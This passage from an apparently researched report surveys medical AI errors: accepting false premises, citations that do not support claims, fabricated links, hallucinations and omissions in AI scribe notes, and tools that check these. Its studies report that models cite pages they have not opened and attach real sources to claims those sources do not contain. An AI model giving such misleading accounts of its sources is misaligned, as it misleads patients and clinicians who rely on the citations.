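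The researchers then added a one-line warning to the prompt. This cut the average rate at which the model accepted a fiction from 65.9% to 44.2%, according to *Clinical AI hallucination*, an article by the software company Respan. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did not help.

All six models are now old, and newer ones are not necessarily better. Respan reports that a 2026 retest found a rate of 65% for GPT-5, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 too, so neither figure describes its current models.

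In a much larger test, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, Omar's group gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. The models accepted errors more often in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media posts, as Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports. This matters for patient records because an invented symptom in a signed AI-drafted note would look as official as those discharge notes.

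The timing of false evidence may also affect how a model responds. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tests what happens when users support a false medical claim with an invented journal article, or with invented experts and guidelines, either in the original question or after the model has answered. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises an experiment of this kind, in which fabricated sources made models more likely to agree with the user when presented with the question, but less likely when presented after the model had answered. A user who wants an independent opinion may therefore do better to ask the question first and mention the supposed evidence afterwards.

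### Hallucination traps

Lu and colleagues built a benchmark that tests a wider range of false premises. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to add "hallucination traps" to realistic medical conversations and to write misleading questions about published case reports. One question is about what a cancer patient's "CRHI" score means for treatment, although no such score exists. In one conversation, the assistant has already told a user with severe chest pain and sweating to rest at home, and the user asks how best to rest. A good answer has to correct that advice and tell the user to get emergency care.

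The benchmark has 20,288 grading criteria, about four per case, and 60 doctors reviewed the cases and criteria. Lu and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of criteria that a model fails. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, at 29.1%, and Qwen3 had the highest, at 59.0%. Claude failed 16.5% of the criteria for conversations but 34.6% of those for case reports, where Gemini did slightly better.

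The 29.1% is the share of criteria that Claude's answers failed, not the share of answers that contained a hallucination. If every answer had four criteria, anywhere from 29% to 100% of answers could have failed at least one, depending on how the failures cluster. Some criteria also concern omissions. The CRHI question, for example, requires the answer to discuss the patient's kidney function, so a model could fail that criterion without inventing anything.

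Another weakness is that DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own, and Gemini was tested on traps it had written. The traps were designed to cause errors, so the rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use.

Lu and colleagues did not test warnings in the prompt, and all six models date from 2025. Some newer models did well at identifying missing information in the text-only cases of MedBench v5, but rejecting a false detail already in the prompt is a different task.

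### What the defences cost

A prompt warning is easy to add, but it could also make a model doubt true statements. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions contain an invented detail. A warning as effective as the one in Omar and colleagues' study would prevent the model from accepting about two of those details. If it also made the model challenge a true detail in 1% of the other 990 questions, that would add about ten needless objections.

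A curated collection limits the system to sources such as guidelines and indexed journals. It would have kept out the bixonimania blog posts and preprints, but it could have let in the *Cureus* article, which the journal did not retract for 16 months. Many rare diseases and new drugs have no guideline, so for questions about them the system has to abstain or let the model answer from its training.

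Retraction checks remove very little useful material, since journals retract only a tiny share of papers. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking a model's citations after it has written its answer, using Crossref or PubMed, which record retractions. But these checks catch a paper only after the journal has retracted it. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Wakefield's paper, and *Nature* took 18 to retract a 2006 Alzheimer's paper.

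Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools should exclude retracted papers or clearly label them, while general chatbots may do better to label them. A parent who asks about Wakefield's study needs to learn that *The Lancet* retracted it, and a system that had removed the paper entirely might be unable to provide that information.

Ranking sources by quality can also discard good answers. If Oumi's figures for Facebook applied to a system with 91% accuracy, rejecting every answer that cited Facebook would remove about seven correct answers for each wrong one. Favouring prestigious sources would not help with errors in those sources, and in Omar's larger study, hospital notes misled models more often.

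Sorting by date helps when a new guideline replaces an old one. But a strict age limit would exclude older trials that remain the best evidence, and a newly updated web page can still contain outdated advice. Recording which guideline replaces which is safer, although someone has to keep that record current for every organisation in the collection.

A system could also require several sources to agree before it states a medical fact, but it would have to trace where each source got its information. By the end of 2024, bixonimania had appeared in two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article, and the information in all five came from the same team in Gothenburg.

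## Citations that do not support the claim

An answer can cite an accurate source for a claim the source does not contain. Web search has made invented sources and other reference failures much rarer, but these content failures remain common.

### Why search prevents one failure better than the other

Without search, a model has to produce citations from memory and may invent a plausible title or web address for a source that doesn't exist. When a system searches first, the model can copy a real address from its prompt. But a citation with a real address can still fail to support the claim, because the model may write a sentence that goes further than the pages it found, or attach the sentence to the wrong page.

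A cited paper can exist and still not support the claim. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions and cite papers in seven formats, apparently from memory. One format was the PMID, a paper's serial number in the PubMed index. Every PMID matched a paper, probably because PubMed numbers its papers in sequence, so most plausible numbers belong to one. But the paper did not support the claim in 96% of cases for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5.

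In five ordinary citation styles, such as APA and Vancouver, 45% to 83% of the citations matched a paper. Depending on the style, 43% to 56% of GPT-4o's matched citations and 45% to 53% of GPT-5's did not support the claim. GPT-5 made 19 to 36 claims per answer, compared with five to seven for GPT-4o, so a similar failure rate meant many more unsupported claims per answer.

Models with search tools rarely invent papers. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations from models that could search biomedical databases, and only 0.7% did not exist. An automated judge found that 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that didn't support the claim, while a judge from another model family found 10.6%. In one answer, the model reported that a Covid vaccine was about 91% effective and named the right trial, but the PMID belonged to an eye study. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also found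 that content failures remained common with web search.

### Links to pages that never existed

Some products invent links even when they search. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify each article. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

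More recent tests have found lower rates. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) estimated that 3% to 13% of links were fabricated, depending on the model. They counted a link as fabricated if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these links may once have worked.

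In one study, deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But the study included only two agents, and the higher rate is due to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which fabricated 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%. In a separate test across 32 fields, medicine had one of the highest rates of dead links of any kind, from 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

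Software can find most of these links without analyzing the answer's meaning. Rao and colleagues built urlhealth, a tool that tests whether a link opens and looks for an archived copy if it doesn't. They let three models call it while answering 435 questions, so the models could replace bad links before finishing.

| Model | Dead links without urlhealth | Dead links with urlhealth |
|---|---|---|
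| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The tool, urlhealth, could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would put the true rates nearer 1% to 3%. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. Urlhealth doesn't compare the page with the claim, so it has no effect on content failures.

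### SourceCheckup's test of medical answers

To measure content failures in medicine, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, developed SourceCheckup. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page, such as a Mayo Clinic fact page.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
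3. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements.
4. Software downloads the sources.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. A statement passes if at least one source supports it.

The last rule is lenient, because a statement passes even if the answer attaches the wrong source from its list.

A study in *Nature Communications* put 800 questions to seven models, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, about ten per answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Across the seven models, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported.

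An earlier preprint by the same group, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), described the method and used 1,200 questions and older models. Three doctors judged 284 of the pairs, and GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority's 88% of the time. Its verdicts matched those of individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another (83% to 88%). Doctors also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

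The preprint's results show how differently search affects the two kinds of failure.

| Model in the 2024 preprint | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 without search | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 without search | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium without search | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro without search | 41% | 14% | 8% |

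With search, GPT-4's broken links fell from 31% to 1%, but its unsupported statements fell only from 58% to 31%.

### Why unsupported statements cluster

With 31% of statements unsupported, it is surprising that as many as 54% of answers passed in full. GPT-4 with search averaged 6.18 statements per answer. If each statement had a 69.4% chance of support, independently of the others, the share of answers with full support would be about

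0.694^6.18 = 10%

The unsupported statements must be concentrated in some of the answers. If errors were independent, the pass rate would be 54% only if answers averaged fewer than two statements, and they are longer than that.

One reason is that over 20% of the answers gave no source at all, so every statement in them counted as unsupported. If that share was exactly 20% and those answers were of average length, about 87% of statements in the other answers had support. If errors in those other answers were independent, 33% of all answers would be fully supported. The type of question probably explains part of the remaining gap. Almost 80% of answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages were fully supported, compared with about 30% for questions based on Reddit's r/AskDocs. The Reddit questions often require several sources.

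In an audit of mental health questions, *Sources of Truth* (2026) found no citations in 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 7.1% of Google's AI Overviews and 0.3% of Perplexity's answers. Bad citations tend to cluster in the same answer, so a reader who finds one has good reason to check the others.

### How claims go beyond their sources

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether models can support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations and sorts the failures by type. The table applies similar categories to an invented source: "Clinicians may consider drug A for adults over 65 with high blood pressure, in whom its use was associated with fewer strokes."

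| Type of failure | Claim in the answer |
|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Drug A also protects the kidneys. |
| Inflated strength | Adults over 65 with high blood pressure should take drug A. |
| Widened scope | Clinicians may consider drug A for any adult with high blood pressure. |
| Association presented as a cause | Drug A prevents strokes in adults over 65 with high blood pressure. |
| Contradiction | Clinicians should not consider drug A for adults over 65. |

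A reader who opens the source can catch the addition about kidneys fairly easily, because the source doesn't mention them. The inflated claims are harder to catch, because the source contains a very similar sentence and the reader has to notice that "may" has become "should".

Models also cite pages they have not opened. Search engines return a snippet of each page, and a model can answer from the snippets alone. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave several models the same search results, and the share of questions they answered without opening a page ranged from 2.6% to 76%. Answers based only on snippets had unfaithful citations 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Models may open pages more often for some kinds of questions, so reading the page may not explain the whole difference.

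### Support for Google's AI Overviews

Newer models have not reliably become better at citing pages that support their answers. The startup Oumi ran the same 4,326 Google searches twice for The New York Times, first in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to the Miami Herald, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Correct answers without full support therefore grew from about 31% to 51% of all answers.

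| Answers | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Some wrong answers contradicted the sources they cited. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of him entering it, but linked to the organisation's list of members, which includes him.

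Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the sources supported each claim. An overview failed if any claim lacked support, even a side remark. In the February test, the sources supported 67% of individual claims. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews than Gemini 2, more of them would fail even if each claim was just as well supported.

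Oumi compared the claims only with the extracts that Google's links pointed to, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the page. It checked HallOumi++ by hand on a small sample, including 25 accurate overviews. Oumi also sells tools for building models of this kind.

Google said the study had "serious holes" because the question set, OpenAI's SimpleQA, contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version of it are within about 3% of each other. That answers the objection about errors, but not the one about what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, and designed the test for models without internet access. The 9% error rate is therefore a poor guide to everyday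 searches. These objections apply less to the change between the two rounds, because both rounds used the same questions.

Health questions produced similar results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) took 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and put them to Google in September 2026. They could check 12,175 cited statements. A public version of Oumi's model found support for 47.1% of them, but it was too strict. When people checked 100 of its verdicts, they disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they found support that the model had missed. Correcting for these errors raises the estimated share of supported statements to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%.

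A further 21% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation. One overview for a parent whose child had bumped their head included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the pages it cited. HealthBench questions are longer than typical searches, but the main results were similar for the shorter questions.

### Longer searches and research agents

Deep research agents read more before they write, so their citations might be more reliable. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine search engines and agents in August 2025. Most were about public debates, and the rest came from experts in medicine and other fields. An automated judge compared each relevant statement with every source the answer listed.

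| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supported |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 58.9% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% |

The judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators. Perplexity's figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its results. Its reports averaged about six citations, 58% of them accurate, so almost all the accurate ones would have to be attached to statements that the researchers considered irrelevant to the question. The large gap between GPT-5's two modes is more informative, because it shows that the same model can cite well or badly depending on the product built around it.

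More searching can also make citations worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. In a further test of two models, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the limit on tool uses, such as web searches, rose from two to 150. More than 92% of links still worked and were relevant, so a reader who checked only for those two things would not have noticed the decline.

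Part of the drop may come from the method, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the citation was not meant to cover.

### Unsupported citations in clinical guidelines

Human authors also cite papers that don't support their claims. Jin and colleagues trained a small model, Med-V1, to compare claims with papers, and ran it on about 57,000 citations from 6,152 clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. It flagged about 5% of the citations as contradicting the guideline's claim. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32. If that sample is typical, at least 1.5% of all the citations contradict the claim they are meant to support. One guideline, for example, cited a small trial as evidence that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial had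 found no lasting benefit.

Med-V1 found at least partial support for only 54% of the guideline citations. By the standard that Jin and colleagues applied to GPT-5, the other 46% would be content failures, a rate close to GPT-5's 45% to 53%. Both rates probably exaggerate the problem, because Med-V1 is given only a paper's title and abstract, and writers often cite a detail from the full text. The comparison suggests that a content failure rate near 50% on this test is not unusual even for careful human writing. But GPT-5 also gave many citations that the researchers could not match to any paper.

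### Whether an unsupported but true statement does harm

A patient who follows correct advice benefits from it even if the citation is wrong. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, overviews that were better supported by their sources did not score higher for accuracy and completeness (the correlation was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). Overviews without citations earned 40% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39%. This may be because Gemini answers mainly from its training, or finds sources after writing the answer.

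Requiring support for every statement would also have drawbacks. As the SourceCheckup preprint points out, a system could get a perfect score by copying its sources word for word. It would then repeat any errors in them and leave out correct advice that the search had missed.

But the audit is weak evidence that support and truth are unrelated. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and errors for only 11%. The audit also compared whole answers, so it cannot show whether an unsupported statement is more likely to be false than a supported one. The Yale-led study of medical retrieval found that statements citing irrelevant passages were more often false.

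When citations fail to support true statements, they also become less useful for finding false ones. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asks, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Suppose that 90 of 100 statements are true, and that the citations fail to support nine of the ten false ones. If they also fail for 5% of the true statements, two-thirds of the failed citations are attached to false statements. If they fail for half of the true statements, only one in six is. A clinician who keeps finding bad citations next to correct statements may reasonably stop treating them as a warning.

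*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) notes that patients may lack the time, language skills, medical knowledge or database access needed to verify an answer. It also notes that a real source can support the claim and still be unsuitable for the person asking.

Citations tend to raise people's trust in an answer, even though most people don't check them. The answer's accuracy matters most for a patient who will act on it without opening a source. Whether the citations support the answer matters more to a clinician who uses it to find relevant literature, because a wrong citation takes time to rule out and leaves the clinician without the evidence they were looking for.

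## Invented and missing facts in clinical notes and summaries

Errors in clinical notes and summaries are easier to confirm than errors in medical advice, because a reviewer can compare the text with the visit recording or the patient's record. For example, a reviewer needs only the transcript to check whether a patient mentioned chest pain, but would need medical knowledge to judge advice about it.

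The damage can last longer, though, because later doctors rely on the signed note and may choose treatments based on a disease the patient never had. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) points out that clinicians copy outdated information from note to note, and that an error can remain in older documents after someone corrects it in a newer one.

### Types of error

Most of the examples below come from two studies. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a commercial AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, tested summaries of reports on thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from a brain artery. The rest come from *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions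 in clinical conversations*, which used simulated medication histories to test a scribe that uses video as well as sound.

| Error | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Invented diagnosis | The draft wrongly states that the patient has diabetes. | Taylor and colleagues |
| Wrong side | The summary places the reopened artery on the wrong side. | Eminovic and colleagues |
| Wrong strength | A 145 mg medicine becomes a 160 mg one. | *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* |
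| Reversed negation | The report describes a bleed during the procedure, but the summary states that there were no complications. | Eminovic and colleagues |
| Plan never discussed | The draft adds an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. | Taylor and colleagues |
| Wrong person | The draft lists a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. | Taylor and colleagues |
| Omitted symptoms | The draft leaves out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. | Taylor and colleagues |
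| Omitted allergy | An allergy to prawns becomes "nil known". | *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* |

In the last example, an omission became a false statement. An empty allergy field would prompt the next clinician to ask about allergies, but "nil known" suggests that someone has already asked.

### Error rates in notes from mock consultations

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count of these errors in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, mostly using GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Each experiment produced 25 notes, 450 in total.

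Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two reviewing each note. They compared every sentence with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was classed as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

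| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. They emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were much more common. The 3.45% omission rate understates how common omissions were, because its denominator includes small talk that no note should contain. The average note left out almost four relevant sentences.

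Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 29% reversed a negation. Another 17% mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient.

The prompt made a large difference to some of these errors.

| Prompt, tested on 25 notes | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
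|---|---|---|---|
| Template for the note | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised template with fuller style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Model lists the facts first, then writes the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Output in fixed fields, first version | 4 or fewer | 61 | 130 |
| Output in fixed fields, final version | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The fuller style rules required the model to include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and always to state whether the patient had drug allergies. They also set a format for recording each medicine, its dose and its frequency. Having the model list the facts first made every kind of error more common, although this step was meant to organise the details more precisely. One likely reason is that the model then wrote the note from its own list, so anything missing or wrong in the list carried over.

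A drop from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the falls in omissions, but the researchers refined the prompts on the same consultations they used for scoring, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes an AI scribe, and they used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

The 1.47% rate is therefore an average over good and bad prompts, not the error rate of a product. The fact-listing prompt alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the 18 experiments also used notes written by clinicians, and the total of 450 appears to include them.

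### Why published rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%

This range appears in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries. The lower figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence. The checklist cites a review, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2025), for the whole range, but does not name the study behind the upper figure or explain what the 61.6% is a percentage of.

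Reported hallucination rates differ partly because some count sentences and others count whole notes or summaries. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, but those sentences could be spread across as many as 162 of the 450 notes, or 36%. This maximum accounts for the 54 hallucinated sentences that the fact-listing prompt produced in just 25 notes. Counted by note, their result may be close to a finding cited by Khoruzhaya and colleagues that 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained a hallucination.

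Hallucination rates also depend on the task and the model. Eminovic and colleagues trained seven small models on 1,900 German thrombectomy reports and tested them on another 100. Radiologists checked the summaries from the best four models and found hallucinations in 23% to 25% of each model's summaries. Of these hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side and 31% the wrong vessel. The reports repeat similar names for sides and vessel segments many times, which makes the names easy to confuse.

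The four models had only seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the researchers had compressed the models to save memory. They did not test a larger model on the same task, so it is unclear from the study how much of the error rate was due to size.

How a study defines hallucination can change the result even more. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, examined summaries of cancer research. Five models compared each fact with the title and abstract of the original paper, and a fact counted as a hallucination if at least three models found it unsupported. The rate was 9.6% for summaries written by models and 40.6% for plain-language summaries written by people.

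The human authors were writing for lay readers about a different set of papers, and the researchers think these writers added background that the abstracts lacked. Such additions counted as hallucinations even when they were true, so the human authors probably weren't inventing findings four times as often.

The checklist should make such differences easier to see. Under its 24 items, researchers should publish their prompts, explain how they detected hallucinations and have at least two independent experts review the summaries. Of 216 publications the team reviewed, 98% did not refer to any reporting standard. However, all 11 experts who agreed on the checklist work in one country, and they have not yet tried it on published papers. Another gap is that only one of the 30 studies in Bednarczyk's review analysed the risk to patients.

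### AI scribes in use

Taylor and colleagues piloted a scribe in real clinics and measured its error rates. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used the scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk if uncorrected).

| Problem in the draft | Drafts affected | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
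|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Real information from the visit included or attributed wrongly | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Any of these | – | 19 (5.3%) |

If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained a serious error. Allowing for chance, the number could range from about 260 to 620. The doctors were supposed to correct these errors before signing, but they made no changes to 15% of the drafts that had editing data.

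A study of groundedness would also count many of the wrongly attributed statements, such as the one about the spouse's medication, as hallucinations.

The true rates may be higher. The doctors judged the drafts from memory rather than against a recording, and they may have overlooked missing details more easily than false ones. That could explain why serious omissions were no more common than serious hallucinations in this study, although they were far more common in Asgari and colleagues' study. The doctors were also volunteers, and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for.

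Other tests show that these errors occur in several products. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found omissions in the output of all six. In the test on simulated medication histories, the scribe recorded 46 of 2,160 details incorrectly, or about 2%. Sixteen of the 46 were errors in a medicine's name, strength or form.

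There are few independent checks of AI scribes in everyday use. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group's rollout in which doctors audited their own notes and reported that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent.

### Errors in speech recognition

A scribe's transcription step can introduce errors of its own. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. This happened more often with people whose speech contained long pauses.

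More recent accounts of scribes mostly describe misheard or missing words. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that a scribe working in Dutch turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart medicine nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. These accounts don't give a rate comparable to Koenecke and colleagues' figure, so they cannot show whether invented passages have become rarer.

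Plausible errors are harder to catch than absurd ones. In the medication histories, the scribe recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin. Both are real combinations for men with urinary symptoms, so the mistake would not look odd in the note.

A perfect transcript doesn't guarantee a correct note either. The cardiologists once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described their cancer history. The treatment was real, but a cardiologist would not normally give that advice.

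### Comparison with notes written by doctors

Doctors also leave things out and make mistakes. In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. Their own best prompts produced notes with fewer errors and omissions than that, but the two studies used different reviewers and definitions.

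Hospital summaries, which draw on many documents, have been harder for models. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) compared doctors' accounts of hospital stays with drafts from a model built into the record system. The model's drafts needed less editing to approach a quality standard and were at least as complete, but they contained more confabulations. Artificial time limits may have affected the results.

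In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the notes that emergency doctors write when they admit a patient to a ward. Three emergency doctors rated 50 pairs of notes, with one in each pair written by a doctor and the other by a system built around a small version of Llama 2. The model's notes scored 4.06 out of 5 for safety, compared with 4.50 for the doctors'.

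The model's notes received the second-worst safety score in 8.7% of ratings for missing information and 7.3% of ratings for faulty logic. No doctor's note received that score in either category. Hallucinations were not the main reason for the gap, since the raters considered all of them to pose little or no risk.

The study also reports "incorrectness" of 9.6% for the model and 2.0% for doctors. These percentages match how far the average correctness scores, 4.52 and 4.90, fell below the maximum of 5, so they are not the share of notes or statements that were wrong, as readers might assume. The model's notes scored higher than the doctors' on automated measures of overlap with reference summaries, but human raters scored the doctors' notes higher. The model had been trained on summaries of the same style, which probably helped it on the automated test.

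### Checking a note against the record

Chung and colleagues built VeriFact to compare a note with the patient's record automatically. It works in three steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the note into statements and the record into facts.
2. For each statement, a search finds the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions.
3. The same model judges whether those facts support the statement, fail to support it or do not address it.

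One summary stated that a patient had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact marked this as unsupported because nurses had recorded that the tube was for a procedure.

The researchers tested VeriFact on two summaries of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, the doctor's original and one written by Llama. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements, taking 1,618 hours in total. The table gives the agreement rates for the Llama-written summaries in the January 2025 preprint. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), the public release of the data, lists a later version of the paper in the journal *NEJM AI*.

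| Unit | Clinicians' agreement with one another | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences, while clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims. Chung and colleagues suggest from these figures that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, but the figures measure different units, and it is easier to agree with a consensus than with another individual. If clinicians' mistakes are independent, each clinician would match the consensus on about 94% of claims, which is more often than VeriFact did, and on about 92% of sentences, which is about the same as VeriFact.

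Most statements in the model-written summaries were supported, so these figures mainly reflect agreement on supported statements. When at least one clinician called a statement unsupported, pairs of clinicians gave it the same label only 34% of the time, which is about the rate that results when one clinician disagrees with the other two.

VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own summaries. Even with the two negative labels combined, it matched the consensus on only about 79% of statements. Doctors had included information from bedside conversations and from notes missing from the dataset, so a true statement could lack support. The same problem could arise when a doctor edits an AI draft to add something that isn't in the record.

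Like other claim-by-claim checks, VeriFact cannot detect omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a test for them in which clinicians list the key facts a discharge summary should include, and several models vote on whether each fact is there. The vote agreed with the majority of seven doctors at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. But a clinician has to write the list for each patient, so the method is better suited to testing a system than to checking every draft.

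VeriFact is also limited because it treats the record as true. If a doctor signs a note with an invented diagnosis of diabetes, VeriFact can count that note as support for a later draft that repeats the diagnosis.

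## Harmful errors in clinical recommendations

A clinical recommendation can be dangerous even if every statement in it is true. NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice that Wu and colleagues built from doctors' questions to specialists, includes the case of a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who has recovered from a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised her doctor to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose more slowly, with drugs to prevent a reaction, and warning her of a high risk that a second reaction would be worse. Someone checking Gemini's answer for false statements might find little wrong with it, because the danger is in the advice to give the dose.

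Counting false statements misses omissions. To score harm, researchers need a list of what a doctor should and should not do in each case and a rating of how much damage each mistake could cause.

### How NOHARM scores harm

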